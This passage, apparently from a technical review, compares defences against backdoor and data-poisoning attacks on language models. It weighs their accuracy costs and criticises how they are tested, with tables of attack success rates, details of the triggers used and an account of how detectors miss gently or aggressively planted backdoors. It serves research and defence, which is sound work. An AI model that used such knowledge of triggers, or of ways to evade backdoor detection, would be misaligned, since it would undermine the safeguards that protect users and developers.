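| MuScleLoRA | BERT-base | Training data | 94.63% → 12.94% | 91.27% → 86.54% | −4.73 |
| MuScleLoRA | Llama-2-7B | Training data | 98.13% → 10.64% | 95.39% → 94.62% | −0.77 |
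| DPoE with R-Drop | BERT-base | Training data | 97.81% → 6.14% | 90.94% → 91.16% | +0.22 |
| DPoE with R-Drop | Llama-2-7B | Training data | 93.75% → 7.32% | 95.77% → 94.63% | −1.14 |
| P2P | Qwen-3-8B | Training data | 99.78% → 6.03% | 94.56% → 95.72% | +1.16 |
| P2P | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Training data | 100% → 4.06% | 95.00% → 96.76% | +1.76 |
| RoRA | BERT-large | Base model | 99.70% → 7.48% | 92.00% → 92.46% | +0.46 |
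| RoRA | LLaMA | Base model | 100% → 2.31% | 95.94% → 93.74% | −2.20 |
| Obliviate with LoRA | RoBERTa-base | Base model | 100% → 2.76% | 94.01% → 91.76% | −2.25 |

This table can't reliably rank the methods because the "before" figures come from different kinds of training. Moderate fitting is compared with the same adapter with a wider bottleneck, MuScleLoRA with full fine-tuning, and RoRA with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA lowered BERT's accuracy to 89.07%, so MuScleLoRA's other parts account for only a little over half of its 4.73-point loss. Against full fine-tuning, RoRA's 0.46-point gain on BERT-large becomes a 0.60-point loss, and its 2.20-point loss on LLaMA becomes a 1.54-point gain. The LLaMA baseline is also uncertain, since *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* reports LoRA's accuracy as 95.94% in its main results and 94.38% in its ablation.

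The methods also train on different data. RoRA and Obliviate train on clean data, so wrong labels can't lower their accuracy. The other methods train on poisoned data, with poison ratios of 2% for P2P, 5% for DPoE and 10% for MuScleLoRA.

Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 reviews, so DPoE's gain on BERT is four reviews, or about 0.2 points. If two equally accurate models disagree on 6% of the reviews, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.6 points.

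### What the accuracy figures do show

MuScleLoRA's loss of almost five points on BERT is too large to be due to chance, but its loss on Llama-2-7B is under one point. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to keep their accuracy under the defence. Their other results only partly support this. With the same dataset and trigger, MuScleLoRA lowered accuracy by 6.31 points on RoBERTa-base, 1.70 on BERT-large and 0.99 on RoBERTa-large, but by 3.51 on GPT2-XL, the largest of these four models.

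The loss also depends on the task. On AG News, which has four labels, BERT-large lost 4.13 points and RoBERTa-large lost 3.58. Film reviews may simply be easy for a large model, especially since the Llama-2-7B run relied on only its 128 trusted examples.

DPoE, P2P and RoRA each have at least one row with no loss. A defence can also raise accuracy, because the undefended model may have learned from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on clean data without a defence, and its accuracy on SST-2 was 91.16%, the same as with DPoE on poisoned data. On the offensive tweets in OffensEval, DPoE scored 84.87%, against 83.47% for the clean model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the original dataset already contained some wrong labels, and that DPoE's method for handling unreliable labels helped with those too.

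Of the three main classification datasets, P2P raised average accuracy only on SST-2, where Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 1.23 points. Averaging their results over both models and all six attacks gives a loss of about 0.9 points on AG News and 0.8 on the customer reviews in CR. On arithmetic word problems, individual results ranged from a gain of 3.54 points to a loss of 2.52. RoRA's results also vary by task. On the grammar task CoLA, when the attack used a sentence trigger, RoBERTa-large scored 79.39% under RoRA, compared with 82.39% under LoRA and 85.68% under full fine-tuning.

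### What average accuracy hides

A defence can leave average accuracy almost unchanged and still make the model much worse on a small group of inputs. Backdoor patterns occur in few training examples, but so do some legitimate patterns, such as those in unusual kinds of reviews. Any method that blocks backdoors by keeping a model from learning rare patterns therefore risks keeping it from learning the legitimate ones too.

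Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the mixture of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news items that they used to study learning order. None of the data was poisoned, so all of it was worth learning. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each task under their three controls. The bottleneck rows use generated LoRA, and the others use full fine-tuning.

| Control | Setting | Film reviews | News items |
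|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck dimension | 32 | 94.56% | 95.42% |
| | 6 | 93.47% | 89.82% |
| | 1 | 92.20% | 71.21% |
| Epochs | 10 | 94.95% | 92.79% |
| | 1 | 93.68% | 83.92% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| | 0.000001 | 93.41% | 78.82% |
| | 0.0000005 | 91.93% | 69.13% |

Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 1 raised the error rate from 5.4% to 7.8% on film reviews and from 4.6% to 28.8% on news items. If news items made up 1% of the test set, their higher error rate would lower average accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

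The same bottleneck of 1 that suppressed much of the news-sorting task didn't guarantee protection. In the backdoor experiments, it left the Biblical-style trigger with an attack success rate of 60.86%. News sorting is a separate task, though, and a rare kind of film review might suffer less because it has more in common with the other reviews.

### Why models need rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why ignoring rare examples lowers accuracy. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the full dataset, but probably wouldn't if the example were missing. The degree of memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

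mem(x, y) = Pr[predicts y for x, trained with (x, y)] − Pr[predicts y for x, trained without it]

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the value is 0.6. Memorisation can be useful because many datasets have a long tail, meaning many groups that are each very rare. For some of these groups, the model has only one example to learn from.

Suppose 10% of film reviews belong to 1,000 unusual kinds, each accounting for one review in 10,000. A random training set of 10,000 reviews will contain exactly one example of about 37% of these kinds, so about 3.7% of future reviews will belong to a kind with only one training example. If the model ignores these single examples and guesses, it gets half of those reviews wrong and loses about 1.8 points of accuracy.

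*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. Unlike isolated errors, poisoned reviews share a trigger, but this makes the trigger more common than many legitimate patterns. Lelle's adapters learned the trigger "cf" from 25 examples. A general limit strict enough to prevent that would presumably also block most legitimate patterns with 25 examples or fewer, since these are usually more complicated than "cf".

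*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts those results as support, but warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features may also help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, a defence that suppresses rare features could also cause errors on inputs unlike any single training example.

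*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training with DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise, lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. A model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. The same effect appeared in several other tasks, including sentiment analysis.

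Both the noise and the clipping in DP-SGD reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In a batch of 200 examples, a group that makes up half the data supplies about 100 gradients, while a group that makes up 1% supplies two, so the same amount of noise affects the smaller group more. Clipping shortens the largest gradients, which tend to come from examples that the model still gets wrong. Poisoned examples also have large gradients, so clipping weakens both a backdoor and what the model learns from unusual but correct examples. No one seems to have repeated these measurements on a recent large language model.

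The other defences probably affect rare patterns in different ways. On BERT, MuScleLoRA steers training towards 96 trusted examples. A pattern that occurs in 1% of reviews has a 38% chance of being absent from all 96, in which case the steering does little to help the model learn it. DPoE reduces the influence of examples that a shallow model finds easy, so it should preserve difficult rare cases, but it could suppress a simple but useful cue, such as the word "refund" in customer complaints. Average accuracy on a standard test set would not reveal either problem.

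### Data, training time and tuning

Accuracy is only part of the cost. The table lists what else each method requires.

| Method | Trusted examples | Extra work in training | Change when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fitting | None | Very little, and fewer epochs save time | None |
| MuScleLoRA | 96 or 128 | A second gradient at every step | None |
| DPoE | None | A second, smaller model | None |
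| P2P | Probably 20% to 30% of the dataset's size | 20% to 30% more examples | A fixed prompt on every input |
| RoRA | A clean training set | 6% to 17% more time per step | None |
| Obliviate | A clean training set | Two extra loss terms | None |

P2P's prompt is a small change, but every application that calls the model has to include it. Zhao and colleagues note that this limits the method's use in zero-shot settings, where a model takes on tasks without further training. They also say the reserved examples, which receive the defender's trigger, may be a security risk. In their tests on Qwen-3, using fewer of these examples still weakened the backdoor but left accuracy below 95%, while using more brought accuracy close to 97%.

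Tuning may take more time than training. With MuScleLoRA on BERT-large, too low a learning rate kept the model from learning the task, and too high a rate let it learn the backdoor. Setting the maximum share of the untrusted gradient involved the same trade-off, and the scaling factors need trial runs for each model. P2P was easier to tune. Two different prompts gave similar results, and a higher LoRA rank raised accuracy and lowered ASR. This contradicts the usual advice to keep the rank low, so settings that suit one defence may be wrong for another.

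### Choosing a setting when there may be no poison

The film-review company has to pay these costs without knowing whether anyone has attacked it. A rough calculation can help it decide how much accuracy to give up. A defence is worthwhile if

π × T × (ASR₀ − ASR₁) × h > N × Δ

Here π is the probability that the data contain a working backdoor, T is the number of triggered inputs the company expects if there is one, and ASR₀ and ASR₁ are the attack success rates without and with the defence. On the other side, N is the number of ordinary inputs, Δ is the loss of clean accuracy, and h is the number of ordinary errors that are as bad as one error chosen by an attacker.

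Suppose the company processes a million ordinary reviews a year and the defence lowers accuracy on them by one point, causing 10,000 extra errors. An attacker would submit 20,000 triggered reviews, and the defence would cut the ASR from 98% to 10%, preventing 17,600 errors. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack that year is above 57%. If an error caused by the attacker is 20 times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 2.8%. With the same weighting and MuScleLoRA's loss of 4.73 points on BERT, the threshold would be about 13%.

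The formula omits the poison ratio because the ratio matters mainly through the two success rates. A defence that works across a wide range of ratios is therefore easier to use. When Zhao and colleagues added more poison to SST-2 with Qwen-3, P2P kept the ASR below 10%. On OffensEval, DPoE's clean accuracy stayed stable as the share of examples with a syntactic trigger rose, while two detection methods lost accuracy.

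If poisoning is unlikely, the loss of accuracy on clean data matters most. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT on clean data, DPoE with R-Drop raised accuracy by 0.60 points on SST-2 and 1.63 on OffensEval, and lowered it by 0.12 on AG News. With P2P, accuracy on clean SST-2 data was about 97%. Obliviate is a reasonable choice for a downloaded base model that may not be poisoned, since it lowered accuracy by at most 1.31 points on unpoisoned models.

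The company then has to decide how strong to make the defence. Tuning for the best accuracy tends to favour a weak setting. The two-point rule that Kim and colleagues used for Obliviate avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR). If the company applied the rule to moderate fitting, with the sentence trigger and the settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, the ASR would be 42% if it shrank the bottleneck, 87% if it reduced the epochs and 94% if it lowered the learning rate.

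An overall limit doesn't protect rare groups either. In the two-task experiment, lowering the learning rate to 0.000001 reduced accuracy by 0.82 points on film reviews and 14.23 on news items. The company should therefore set a separate limit for each group it cares about, such as reviews in dialect or of documentaries. Measuring an accuracy of around 90% to within five points takes about 140 examples. If a group makes up 1% of reviews, a random sample would need about 14,000 reviews to include that many, so the company would have to search for examples from that group.

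The company can't measure the ASR of an unknown trigger, but it can plant its own triggers in copies of the dataset. It could poison 25, 100 and 500 examples with a word trigger, then a sentence trigger, then a style trigger, and discard the models trained on these copies after the test. It would then look for a setting that brings the ASR close to the ordinary error rate in every test and keeps accuracy within the limits. If no setting does both, the company needs a different defence or better data. A setting that passes may still fail against a kind of trigger the company didn't test.

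## How the defences are tested and what the tests miss

Almost all the evidence for these defences comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor themselves. Because they know the trigger, they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after a defence, which the film-review company can't do. How well the results predict protection against a real attacker depends on experimental choices that researchers usually make by convention.

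### The usual protocol

In most experiments, researchers take a labelled dataset, usually SST-2, AG News or a collection of hate speech, and poison a fixed share of it with about four published attacks in turn. They fine-tune a model on each poisoned version with and without the defence, then report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. They usually measure ASR only on test inputs outside the target class, as does *BITE* (2022), which introduced another attack on text.

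Much of the uniformity comes from a shared toolkit, OpenBackdoor, which *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced with 12 attacks and 5 defences. Liu and colleagues used it to poison the data in their tests of DPoE. By 2025 the models had grown to 8 billion parameters in Zhao and colleagues' P2P experiments, but the tests followed the same pattern.

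Results from different papers are hard to compare. BKI, for example, is a filter that discards training examples containing suspicious keywords. When it was used to defend BERT-base against the sentence trigger on SST-2, the attack still succeeded 33.6% of the time in tests by Cui and colleagues and 99.9% of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues. Cui's group poisoned 10% of the examples and Liu's group 5%, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of 66 points.

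When Zhao and colleagues ran BKI as a baseline on SST-2, clean accuracy was usually around 90% or higher, but in two tests it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Those two figures probably come from failed training runs, so they are weak evidence about BKI.

### What a clean model scores

Even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes, so the ASR would stay above zero under a perfect defence. Liu and colleagues measured this floor by giving triggered test inputs to a BERT model trained on clean data. The table compares it with the ASR of a model trained on poisoned data using DPoE (with R-Drop).

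| Dataset | Trigger | Model trained on clean data | DPoE | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word | 11.2% | 6.1% | −5.0 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 21.9% | 12.6% | −9.3 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.2 |
| SST-2 | Mixture | 20.6% | 12.7% | −8.0 |
| AG News | Word | 0.7% | 0.9% | +0.2 |
| AG News | Sentence | 0.7% | 0.8% | +0.2 |
| AG News | Syntax | 5.2% | 11.3% | +6.1 |
| AG News | Mixture | 2.1% | 10.1% | +8.0 |

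Clean training does no better than DPoE's 23.0% for the syntactic trigger on SST-2, even though this seems to be DPoE's worst result. DPoE's 11.3% on AG News is lower, but it is more than twice the figure for clean training.

The clean model got only 8.8% of ordinary SST-2 reviews wrong, so adding the trigger must itself cause errors. Cui and colleagues used a sentence-comparison model to measure how much of a review's meaning each type of trigger preserves. On a scale where 100 means identical, reviews scored 93 with a rare word added, 84 with a sentence added, 66 after syntactic rewriting and 59 after style rewriting. Some of the rewritten reviews may no longer express the original opinion, in which case the model's changed answer is correct.

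The simplest correction is to subtract the floor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) defines the attack success rate difference as

ASRD = |ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p)|

where f_p is a model trained on poisoned data, f_c is one trained on clean data, and T_p is the same set of triggered test inputs for both. The paper used this to measure attacks, and concluded that the trigger doesn't cause most of the errors credited to the stealthier ones. To measure a defence, f_p becomes the defended model. It is then better to drop the absolute value signs, because scoring below the floor means something different from scoring above it.

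It can also help to calculate the share of the backdoor's effect that a defence removed:

(ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / (ASR without defence − floor)

For the syntactic trigger on AG News, this is (99.8 − 11.3) / (99.8 − 5.2), or 94%.

On SST-2, DPoE scored below the floor with every trigger. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that DPoE also resists misleading cues that the triggers add to the text. But DPoE's main model may instead be avoiding the target label, which would cause more mistakes on reviews where that label is correct. Clean accuracy for each class, unlike the overall average, would show which explanation is right.

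MuScleLoRA's results also look better when compared with the floor, the ASR measured without any poisoned training data. Cui and colleagues removed every poisoned example from SST-2 before training BERT-base, and measured ASRs of 12.3% for the word trigger, 15.4% for the sentence trigger, 32.5% for syntax and 29.0% for style. MuScleLoRA's figures for the same model and dataset were 12.9%, 19.0%, 25.1% and 33.2%. Its apparent weakness against the style trigger may therefore be mostly ordinary classification error. The comparison is rough because floors vary between experiments (15.4% and 21.9% for the sentence trigger), so each experiment should measure its own. But no plausible floor would explain the 61% ASR that remained for the style trigger after moderate fitting.

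A text generator's attack success rate (ASR) can be so high before poisoning that the ASR alone is almost meaningless. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) tested whether a trigger could make chat models comply with harmful requests. Before any poisoning, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83.2% of the requests that contained the trigger. Five attacks raised this to an average of 88.9%, so a defence that perfectly restored the original model would still appear to fail. Comparing compliance with and without the trigger is more informative. The poisoned models, which had also trained on refusals, complied with only 57.6% of requests without the trigger, 31 percentage points less than with it.

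The same paper reports an ASR of 51% to 57% for unpoisoned models on flipping the sentiment of film reviews. The rates are probably this high because the paper counts reviews for which the attacker's label is correct. The definition in *BITE* excludes those reviews.

### Choosing settings by the result

A real defender can't see the attack success rate (ASR), so a paper that uses it to choose the defence's settings will report better protection than a user would get. Random variation alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose ten settings all have a true ASR of 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. If the researchers try each setting once and report the lowest ASR, it will be about 32% on average.

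One defence that Li and colleagues tested was changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They tuned it by result, searching from 0 to 3 and settling on 0.5 against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests and 3.0 against backdoors that make it refuse harmless ones. To make that choice, a defender would have to know what the backdoor does. At 3.0, the ASR for refusals fell from 84.1% to 18.1%, but a temperature that high tends to turn a model's output into nonsense, which would contain few refusals but also few useful answers. The paper's measure of text quality didn't change, presumably because it isn't calculated from the text generated at that temperature.

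Some of the training defences avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues chose Obliviate's settings by applying their two-point limit on lost accuracy, which requires only clean validation data. DPoE and Nested PoE use training examples suspected of being poisoned as a substitute test set, though this may have led to poor settings when Graf and colleagues re-ran DPoE.

Tang and colleagues used one threshold for all their main honeypot experiments, and Wu and colleagues used one group of settings per model for MuScleLoRA. This rules out tuning to each attack separately, but the attack success rate could still have influenced the choice of shared values. RoRA's published figures are from the best of several runs, and a defender would have no way to tell which run was best.

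### Attackers who know the defence

The four standard attacks are older than most of the defences, so they weren't designed to exploit them. The designer of an adaptive attack knows which defence the attack will face and tailors it to exploit that defence.

Tang and colleagues tested their honeypot on RoBERTa-base against three such attacks, all using a sentence trigger and meant to make poisoned examples harder to tell apart from clean ones. Individually, the attacks succeeded 7.6% to 18.3% of the time, and all three combined succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary sentence trigger. Without the honeypot, every version succeeded at least 90% of the time.

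That is better evidence than most papers offer, but the attacks came from an earlier study and didn't target the honeypot's main assumption, that the lowest layers can recognise the trigger. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the defence depends on this assumption. When they attached the honeypot to any layer from 0 to 3, the ASR stayed below 10%, but it was noticeably higher on layers 4 to 6, where clean and poisoned examples are harder to distinguish.

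*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) proposes a defence that looks for elements repeated unusually often in the training data. It argues that an adaptive attack is hard without full control of training, and treats a very low poison ratio as the adaptive case. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker who only supplies data still chooses the trigger and writes the examples, and the attacks on the honeypot changed only those two things.

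Since the honeypot's ASR varied from one of these attacks to the next, surviving a single adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety.

Each defence relies on assumptions about how a backdoor differs from the task, and these are its most likely weak points. DPoE, for example, assumes that a small model learns the trigger quickly. The evidence for these assumptions comes from triggers that researchers chose because they were known to work, and even with those the assumptions sometimes fail. The style trigger survived the re-run of DPoE, and the syntactic trigger survived moderate fitting.

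A trigger chosen to break such an assumption may make a weaker attack, as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* argues. But few experiments have measured how much weaker the attack would be on language models, and an attack can be worthwhile with a success rate far below 98%.

### How strongly the attacker trained the backdoor

A detector can also look reliable because it has been tested only on backdoors planted with default training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied detectors that judge whether a finished model contains a backdoor. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base using default, gentle and aggressive training, which differed in poison ratio, learning rate and number of epochs. Gentle and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than default training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset,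 trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to zero.

Two of the three detectors search for a string that makes the model give the attacker's answer with a low loss. In the case Yan and colleagues examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after default training but about 5.0 after gentle training, high enough that a search that reached the trigger would probably have rejected it. After aggressive training, the loss changed so abruptly around the trigger that the search had no gradient to follow.

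This lesson applies only partly to poisoned training data, where the defender sets the learning rate and the number of epochs, and the attacker can influence the backdoor's strength only through the poisoned examples. It applies directly to a poisoned base model, because the attacker controls the entire first training run. According to Luong and Chen's formula for RoRA, overriding a stronger backdoor takes a proportionally stronger update. Tests of RoRA, W2SDefense and CROW should therefore include backdoors planted at several strengths. Kim and colleagues came closest to such a test when they enlarged the poisoned model's weights to attack Obliviate.

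### Poison ratios and numbers of examples

Most of these experiments use a poison ratio between 2% and 20%. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on the ratio, so the same ratio can represent very different attacks. The table uses the training set sizes in OpenBackdoor.

| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoned at 2% | Poisoned at 10% | Poisoned at 20% |
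|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (hate speech) | 5,823 | 116 | 582 | 1,165 |
| SST-2 | 6,920 | 138 | 692 | 1,384 |
| AG News | 108,000 | 2,160 | 10,800 | 21,600 |

The 25 examples that gave Lelle a reliable backdoor would be 0.36% of SST-2 and 0.02% of AG News. Using more poison isn't always a harder test, because filters and weak models both depend on the poison being conspicuous, and thousands of examples with the same trigger are easier to learn than 25. One of the three adaptive attacks tested against the honeypot used the fewest poisoned examples that still gave an ASR above 90% without a defence, and the honeypot reduced that ASR to 7.6%. Few of the other defences have had an equivalent test.

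### Larger models and free text

The models in these tests are old as well as small. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still runs its main experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and describes it as commonly used to evaluate work on backdoors. Using the same model makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't show how the defences behave on newer models.

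Larger models can be easier or harder to attack. Li and colleagues tested an attack that edits a model's weights directly. On SST-2 it succeeded about 99% of the time with GPT-2 but only 61% to 71% of the time with Llama-3-8B, and they suggest that a larger model's spare parameters make it harder to find the ones to edit. Another attack puts worked examples with a false reasoning step in the prompt. On arithmetic word problems, it led Llama-2-7B to the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time and Llama-3-70B 84.4% of the time, because the larger model was better at following the false reasoning. Neither attack poisons training data, but together they show that tests on small models can't establish whether larger models will be more or less vulnerable.

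The measured success of the reasoning attack also depends heavily on how success is defined. Llama-2-7B included the false step in 82.5% of its answers, almost ten times as often as it reached the attacker's exact answer. A defence that only made the model worse at arithmetic would lower the exact-answer rate but leave the backdoor in place. Papers on free-text output should therefore report both whether the backdoor affected the output and whether the attacker got the intended result.

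Test sets for generators are also small. Li and colleagues set aside 120 harmful requests for testing, so at an attack success rate of 85% the standard error is about three percentage points. A difference of that size between two defences could easily be due to chance.

### What the benchmarks cover

OpenBackdoor and BackdoorLLM compare many attacks and defences under common conditions, but neither published comparison includes the robust training methods described here. All the training-time defences that Cui and colleagues compared were filters. Their own filter, CUBE, was the only one that worked against the syntactic and style triggers, and it still left an ASR of 45.6% for the syntactic trigger on SST-2.

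In their tests of poisoned base models, the researchers used six attacks to plant backdoors with SST-2, then fine-tuned each model on clean IMDB reviews, which are more numerous and about twelve times as long. Without any defence, the ASR of three attacks fell from 100% to about 20% or less. When the researchers instead planted the backdoors with IMDB and fine-tuned on clean SST-2 reviews, all six attacks stayed at 70% or above. A defence like RoRA could therefore appear highly effective even if it did nothing, if it were tested only on models poisoned with SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDB.

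For BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues ran over 200 experiments and tested seven defences, all of which act on a finished model or its inputs and outputs. For six of the defences, the table gives the average ASR over five attacks on Llama-2-7B. The seventh, which asked GPT-4 to spot prompts with triggers, had trouble detecting the refusal attacks.

| Defence | Backdoor causes refusals | Backdoor causes harmful compliance |
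|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Lower numerical precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Removing less important weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CLEANGEN | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

Only CLEANGEN had any real effect on harmful compliance when measured against the undefended rate of 84.2% in the paper's main results. The paper's comparison of defences instead uses an undefended rate of 96.1%, which makes every defence look somewhat useful, but the five figures behind that average are identical to the paper's results for sentiment misclassification.

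CROW stopped nearly all backdoors that cause refusals but failed completely against those that make a model comply with harmful requests, which is consistent with later tests by other teams. BackdoorLLM's developers probably didn't choose settings to make CROW fail, since two of them had also worked on it. Li and colleagues think refusal backdoors are easier to remove because they always produce much the same sentence, while harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that some defences weaken a model's safety training. A defence tested only on refusals could therefore seem more effective than it is.

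*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes that poison can also enter a language model through pretraining, human feedback or examples in the prompt. Training defences have mostly been tested on poisoned fine-tuning data. These tests also put the trigger in the input, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, showed that it can instead be a word in the model's own earlier reply. Tests of robust training include agents even less often, and Ghitu and Wicker's voting method certified the choice of software tool but did not cover triggered backdoors.

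Defences that work for classifiers don't always work for text generators. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* notes that a filter looking for words closely tied to one label can't work on data without labels.

### A convincing test

A test that would give the film-review company good reason to trust a defence could look like this:

1. **Train four models for each attack**, on clean and on poisoned data, with and without the defence. Repeat each run at least five times, and measure all four on the same inputs with and without the trigger. Report clean accuracy for each class as well as overall.
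2. **Choose the settings as a defender would**, from clean accuracy or the training data alone. Then freeze them and test on types of trigger that played no part in developing the method.
3. **Set the amount of poison as a number of examples**, starting with the fewest that reliably plant the backdoor in an undefended model and going up to 10% of the data. For a poisoned base model, vary the strength of the backdoor, and check that it survives ordinary fine-tuning.
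4. **Let someone outside the team attack the defence** with full knowledge of how it works, and ask them to aim at its central assumption.
5. **Include a recent text generator**, with one backdoor that causes refusals and another that removes them. Use several hundred test prompts and report both a strict and a loose measure of success.
6. **Compare the defence with cheaper alternatives**, such as a good filter, or training only on whatever trusted examples the defence requires.
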